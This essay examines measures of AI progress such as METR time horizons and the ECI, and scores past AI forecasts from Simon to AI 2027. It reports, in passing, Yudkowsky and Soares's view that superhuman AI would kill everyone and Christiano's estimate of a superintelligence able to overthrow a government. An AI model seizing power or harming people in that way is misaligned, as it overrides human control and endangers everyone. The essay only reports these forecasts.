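Earthquakes of magnitude 5, 6 and 7 are evenly spaced on the magnitude scale, but each releases about 32 times as much energy as the one before. Nobody has to argue about whether the increase is steady or explosive, because seismologists can convert magnitude to energy and know what each is useful for. AI researchers have no agreed quantity equivalent to energy.

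Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If every hour represents an equal amount of ability, AI improved more between those two releases than in its entire previous history. Few people believe that, which is one reason to prefer a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

Doublings of METR's time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each METR task was for AI models and compared this with how long the task took people. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 of more than two hours, so some of the growth between them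 was easier than it looked. Growth since GPT-5 started well above 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain it.

The distances between models on the ECI have a similar weakness, because they depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-shaped curve. Another curve could fit the results about as well and space the models differently. Benchmark makers also choose questions that separate current models, so a change in how they write tests can look like a change in how fast AI improves.

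The choice of scale affects claims about how fast AI is improving, but not the claim that it is improving, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change which models score higher. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before publicly relies on a version of the ECI, so it mainly means that the models gain twice as many points a year. Their usefulness may not be growing twice as fast.

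Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, but notes that they are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and have deliberately trained their models. Because of this overlap, the three measures may not be independent confirmation of a speed-up, and work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

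Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these measures with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. METR hasn't measured many of the newest models, so Naam uses estimates that convert ECI scores into time horizons. For matching models at 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

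He also compares the internal figures with the best models available on 1 September 2026, which had an estimated 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios are larger partly because they compare different models, so the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are fairer comparisons.

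Even those gaps depend heavily on the choice of 80 percent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, without human help, complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. So at a success rate near 50 percent, OpenAI's internal horizon is roughly two to four hours rather than 12 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tests is then only about 10 to 20 times as long.

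The gap may be larger at 80 percent partly because some tasks at work are impossible, as Naam's critics have objected. Somebody may ask an agent for a result that it can't get from the data, or forget to give it access to a file. Suppose 15 percent of tasks were impossible and GPT-5 did as well on the rest as it did in METR's tests. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, it would need to succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones. Its 80 percent horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than 5, while its 50 percent horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to about 88. If 20 percent of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80 percent horizon.

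The people timed may also differ in how well they know the work. METR times people who are new to a project, and its own engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast on their own code. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of researchers who know its systems well, that difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. The standard for success may differ too. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, whereas a researcher may reject code that passes every test because it is hard to maintain. METR has found that AI's results drop substantially when people judge the whole of its work.

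The gap still matters to an employer, who has to deal with vague requests, missing files and code that nobody wants to maintain. Naam is right that METR's horizon greatly overstates the length of job a company can expect an AI to finish. METR gives much the same warning, but many people who share its graph leave it out.

OpenAI's own statements show how easily a single number can mislead. In September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes, because a system that can do a task may not succeed at it four times out of five. An average horizon also hides differences between kinds of tasks, which the company's November post, *Research acceleration: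 The jagged frontier* (2026), examines. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

A forecast depends most on whether the gap stays the same size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons at work double every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tests, they will reach today's test results in about 18 months, or in almost three years if they double every seven months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

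This is his most important claim, but four months allows only about one doubling even at METR's rate. OpenAI says its researchers are also giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks of a given length got harder over the summer, the internal horizon could have grown slowly while the agents improved quickly. Repeating the same internal tasks with each new model would settle the question, unlike comparing whatever people happened to ask for in June and October.

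### Which height matters?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but they don't rely on rising trend lines to make that case. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. They object that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which ability.

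Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A forecaster may know exactly how perplexity will fall over the next two years and still be unable to calculate how well the resulting model will play chess. To find that out, people have to build the model and let it play. They say the point at which AI becomes able to kill everyone can't be calculated from such a trend either.

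METR's measure partly addresses this problem, since a week of programming means more to most people than a perplexity value. But nobody knows, for instance, what horizon AI would need to do research without people. Two forecasters could agree on every number METR has published and still disagree about this. One might think a working month is enough, and the other ten working years. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach the first level in about seven months and the second in a little under three years. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the second would take more than five years.

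New abilities can also emerge that no existing trend line tracked. In Epoch AI's essay on what AI can currently do, Ege Erdil reprints a list of important AI abilities that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016. The list omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among the abilities people cared about most by 2025. Ng was describing the technology of the day for business readers rather than forecasting, but a forecast that extended every item on his list would have predicted better versions of 2016's AI and missed these abilities.

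Erdil prefers to estimate how hard a task is from first principles, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. By his estimates, developers already have about as much computing power as a brain uses, and enough data for most tasks, but their algorithms are worse. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a generous limit on what evolution could have used. Developers had used at most about 10³⁰ by early 2025. He assumes the search is equally likely to succeed in each of the 15 powers of ten in between. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three of them, which gives a 20 percent chance of success. He halves this to 10 percent in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true figure should be higher because more computation can make up for worse algorithms.

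This method can be applied to abilities that AI doesn't have yet, but the result depends on a guess about the size of the search. If 10³⁵ operations were certain to be enough, the same calculation would give 60 percent instead of 20. Like Laplace's uniform prior, Erdil's even spread over powers of ten is simple to use but hard to justify over the alternatives.

His argument suggests that important abilities may arrive earlier than a trend line implies, but they can also arrive later. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If automating AI research depends on abilities like these, models might still be unable to do it even with a horizon of several months on programming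 tasks.

Those zeros don't justify predicting more zeros, though, because when every model fails, a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish one that is nearly good enough from one that is nowhere close. GPT-2 would also have scored zero on every hour-long programming task, and those failures wouldn't have helped anyone predict GPT-5. METR could learn more by having its staff grade the AI-designed tests on a scale, to see whether the bad ones were getting better.

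## How past predictions about AI have turned out

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when AI would gain various abilities, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The early forecasts did badly, and sceptics often cite them against anyone who extrapolates today. But most of the early forecasters weren't extending a measured trend, so their errors don't count against extrapolation.

### Simon, Minsky and the AI winters

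In a November 1957 talk written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The first two predictions came true about 30 years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

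Simon went further in a 1965 book, writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. (His better-known forecast of three to eight years comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, and he later disputed the quotation.)

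Simon and Newell based these forecasts on one program, the Logic Theorist. It had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on logic, and they predicted from this what its successors would do. One program's results are a single data point, which isn't enough to establish a trend.

Chess programs later played in rated tournaments, so their progress could be measured. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the rise in their ratings and predicted that a computer would beat the best human player by 2000. One did in 1997. This is only one success, and people remember it because it was right, but Simon had predicted the same event without any data and was wrong by three decades.

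Funding for AI collapsed twice, in periods known as AI winters, after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. In 1966 a committee of American scientists reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the US government largely stopped funding it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the government ended most of its support for the field. The second winter began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and companies were finding expert systems costly to keep up to date.

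AI kept improving in areas where people measured progress, such as chess. A chess program first earned an American master's rating in 1983, and another was beating grandmasters by 1988, early in the second AI winter. The winters are therefore better evidence about investors' patience than about how fast AI improves. They are still a reason for caution, because progress now depends on far larger investments.

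### Self-driving cars

In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Self-driving cars do work, but they have spread much more slowly than either man predicted. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities.

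Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* explains the delay by arguing that some problems emerge only gradually. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before it can get far enough to encounter windblown trash, and it has to cope with trash before it can cover enough miles to encounter a fire crew. The writer knew of nobody who had predicted that people would deliberately stop the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

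It is hard to predict the date by which AI will reach any particular ability, because the date depends on how many steps remain. For self-driving cars, that number kept growing as engineers learned more. A team that solves ten problems and discovers eight new ones is only two problems closer to finishing, even though it has made a lot of progress.

Self-driving car companies published the number of miles their test cars drove between human interventions, and forecasters could have extrapolated that figure. But nobody knew what number would be enough. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 85 million miles, so even a few million trouble-free miles show little about whether a car is as safe as a human driver.

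A forecast can cite a trend without being an extrapolation of it. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He based the 2024 guess on the growth of AI hardware, which he put at tenfold a year or faster, but new computing capacity was growing only about 2.5-fold a year. Even from the right growth rate, he couldn't have worked out how much hardware AI would need to be smarter than any one human.

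### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of recent forecasts began in 2022, when 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts on these subjects and some were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what AI went on to achieve:

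| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 32, and the experts overestimated it by a factor of 60.

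The most important result for trend extrapolation is that, across the whole set of questions, individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than the algorithm. This is good evidence that people who depart from a trend often do so for bad reasons. It's weaker evidence about fast-moving trends like AI's, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. An algorithm that always predicted no change also beat the individual forecasters, even though it would be a poor way to forecast AI.

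### Forecasts for 2025

AI fell short of some forecasts in a later survey, in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
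| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only nine points in 2025, less than forecasters had expected. According to *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever*, scores on SWE-bench had earlier jumped from 4.4 to 72 percent in twelve months. Forecasters reasoned that scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb, which is true in general. On Cybench, by contrast, some forecasters ignored the existing trend and argued that the tasks sounded hard.

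Revenue was the forecasters' largest underestimate, even though many of them extrapolated. They expected it to double or triple each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had predicted somewhat too much progress on benchmarks and far too little revenue. For 2026 she predicted a best score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a longest METR time horizon of 24 hours, and AI had passed both by November.

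In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's scores about as accurately as people who expected them later, so accuracy on those scores wasn't much of a guide to whose long-range view to trust. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100.

### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared published forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests interpreting a leader's prediction of six months as six to 18 months.

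The researchers' least accurate forecast was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated in a survey when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a $1 million prize each. Their median estimate was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

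He also scored five formal forecasts he had made on a panel in August 2025. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. He expected it to score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53 percent a year before then. His other three forecasts, about METR's time horizon, the use of AI at work and revenue, were inside his stated ranges or on track to be.

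Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He also treated each percentage point on a test as the same gain in ability. Ability and test scores are related by an S-shaped curve, so going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as large a gain in ability as going from 10 to 20, and more than three times as large a gain as going from 10 to 12. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2 to 4 percent can easily miss how fast it will soon rise.

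His overall verdict is probably right, but he doesn't discuss how scoring forecasts early makes AI progress look faster than expected. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he scored them in October. He could already be certain that one of these forecasts was too low if AI had passed it, but he couldn't yet be certain that one was too high, because AI still had time to reach it. For example, Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue may turn out to be too high, but in October he could only say so tentatively.

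His judgment of company leaders is also much looser than his scores for everybody else. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI might be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it works with, but it plainly hadn't across the software industry, so whether he was right depends on whose code he meant. Anthropic's boldest forecast is that AI will have roughly the abilities of top human experts by early 2027, and that deadline hasn't passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance at about 6 percent.

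### *What 2026 Looks Like* and *AI 2027*

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story about AI called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists what he got right. As he forecast, programs that predict text became chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. The largest training run of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and by 2023 revenue from AI was enough to pay for training runs that cost over $100 million.

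Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* sums up the 2021 scenario with "He got it all right", and then admits some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy that same year rather than in 2025. Both came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. (Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is one of the authors of *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.)

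Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. They have graded it in public, which few forecasters do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by the end of 2025 the predicted quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic at 75 percent gives about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

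The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the model behind the scenario predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the group's published graph showed, which contained an error. People who saw only the graph would reasonably call that a miss. The scenario's time-horizon predictions look far less accurate in Naam's comparison with companies' internal data.

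By November 2026, there was at least one measure on which the scenario no longer looked too fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario predicted it would five months later. The calculation depends on METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration is due to AI, which outsiders can't check and Tadepalli disputes.

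The group's dates have also changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. He now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5, and that an AI would need an 80 percent horizon of one year, rather than three, to replace a company's programmers. The second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate, and he made it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. So a good part of the change came from a new opinion about how far away the goal was, which he could not have gotten from a trend line. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, acknowledges that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would, and adds methods based on revenue and on how much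 AI speeds up programmers.

### Predictions of a wall

The opposite forecast, that AI was about to stop improving much, has a worse recent record. In March 2022, Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT came out eight months after the essay, and GPT-4 a year after it. In late 2024, news outlets reported that the leading companies were seeing smaller gains from making models bigger, but reasoning models then improved rapidly. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted in early 2026 held for a few months at most. Todd recalls that when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

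Many people also announced a slowdown when GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. In response, Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* cites METR's time horizons, which were nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which the essay acknowledges suggests a relative slowdown. But the second increase took five months less, so the doubling time fell from about 6.7 months to about 6.1 months, meaning progress had sped up a little on this measure.

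Some of these predictions rested on correct observations. Returns from simply enlarging models may well have fallen in 2024, and language models still make things up, as Marcus has said for years. The mistake was to infer from one weakening method or one remaining fault that overall progress would stop. Predictions of a wall are also hard to score unless they include a measure and a date, and few do. When the trend eventually ends, extrapolating it will give the wrong answer, and anyone who predicts a wall every year will be right that year.

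### How many successes is that?

In recent years, people who extended AI trends have predicted progress better than people who expected the trends to stop. Trusting the same people about the next five years because of this record would repeat the argument from past progress, applied to forecasters instead of models, so the coin-flip objection applies here too. The successful forecasters may have shown skill, or they may have called heads several times while the coin kept landing heads.

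The superforecasters' four misses on AI in the 2022 tournament amount to one bad miss, because the rapid improvement of language models lay behind all of them. If the four results had been independent, the probabilities the superforecasters gave would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, a far worse failure. If the shared cause alone had decided all four, the chance of them all happening could have been as high as 2.3 percent, the probability given to the least likely one.

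Statisticians have a formula for this. If the errors of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, the forecasts carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, twenty correct forecasts count as about 1.2, and a million would count as no more than 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably high, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A forecaster who bet in 2021 that bigger models would keep getting better has therefore had something close to one success, however many detailed predictions followed from it.

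The record of past predictions is especially poor evidence of which forecasters would notice the end of a trend. As long as a trend continues, a forecaster who extrapolates every trend without thinking will have the same excellent record as one who understands exactly what would end it.

Kokotajlo's reputation also raises the problem of choosing one winning coin out of many, since other people wrote scenarios in 2021 that nobody remembers. The 2025 survey gives a fresh test, because he was already well known when he made his forecasts. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he came 41st of 413, and did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than AI made. A top-tenth finish is good, but someone who predicted AI progress much better than everybody else would have ranked higher.

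People who took the trend seriously correctly predicted one very important event, while people who dismissed the trend predicted otherwise. That success is a good reason to take the first group's forecasts seriously, but not to treat their dates as reliable.

### Politics and the economy

Another reason for caution, according to Nardo, is that the successful forecasts were mostly technical. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario predicted a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifted people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological worlds. None of this happened to the extent he expected, and he has said so about the first two. *AI 2027* repeats the pattern. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies and their computing power together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

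Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that forecasters can't tell from a trend line whether America and China will negotiate, or whom voters will blame for lost jobs. This seems right, and the problem affects technical forecasts too. Lifland and colleagues assume in their November forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If a government restricted training next year, the trend could end for a reason that isn't in the past data.

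The dividing line may differ slightly from Nardo's, though. Forecasters seem to do best where they have a long, steady series of measurements, as they do for AI's test scores but rarely for politics. They were badly wrong about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, even though that is a technical problem. People can extrapolate AI revenue, an economic quantity, but they have kept guessing too low. Even *AI 2027* has the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning about $65 billion.

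### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026 Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who is now at Google DeepMind, discussed their forecasts on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that he had expected a debate but found they agreed on much more than he thought. Their main disagreement is over an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that it soon surpasses every human expert. Patel puts Erdil's probability of this happening before 2029 at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo's above 50 percent. In the conversation, Erdil gave a range of 10 to 20 percent over the next three years.

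Erdil and Kokotajlo accept the same record of progress but disagree about how much AI could speed up its own development. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips, and thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that it could. In Davidson's terms, he doubts that *r* is above 1 and stays there for long. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot, unless companies slow down substantially. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, falls between them. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

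Sceptics have been moving towards earlier dates. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu has a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030.

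Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions for 2027, which people can check sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on the large online store Steam. Their larger disagreement, about an intelligence explosion, will be harder to settle, even after 2029. Suppose someone trusts the two men equally today and takes Kokotajlo's probability of an explosion by 2029 as 50 percent and Erdil's as 20 percent. She should put only about 62 percent of her trust in Erdil if there is no explosion by then, and about 71 percent in Kokotajlo if there is one.
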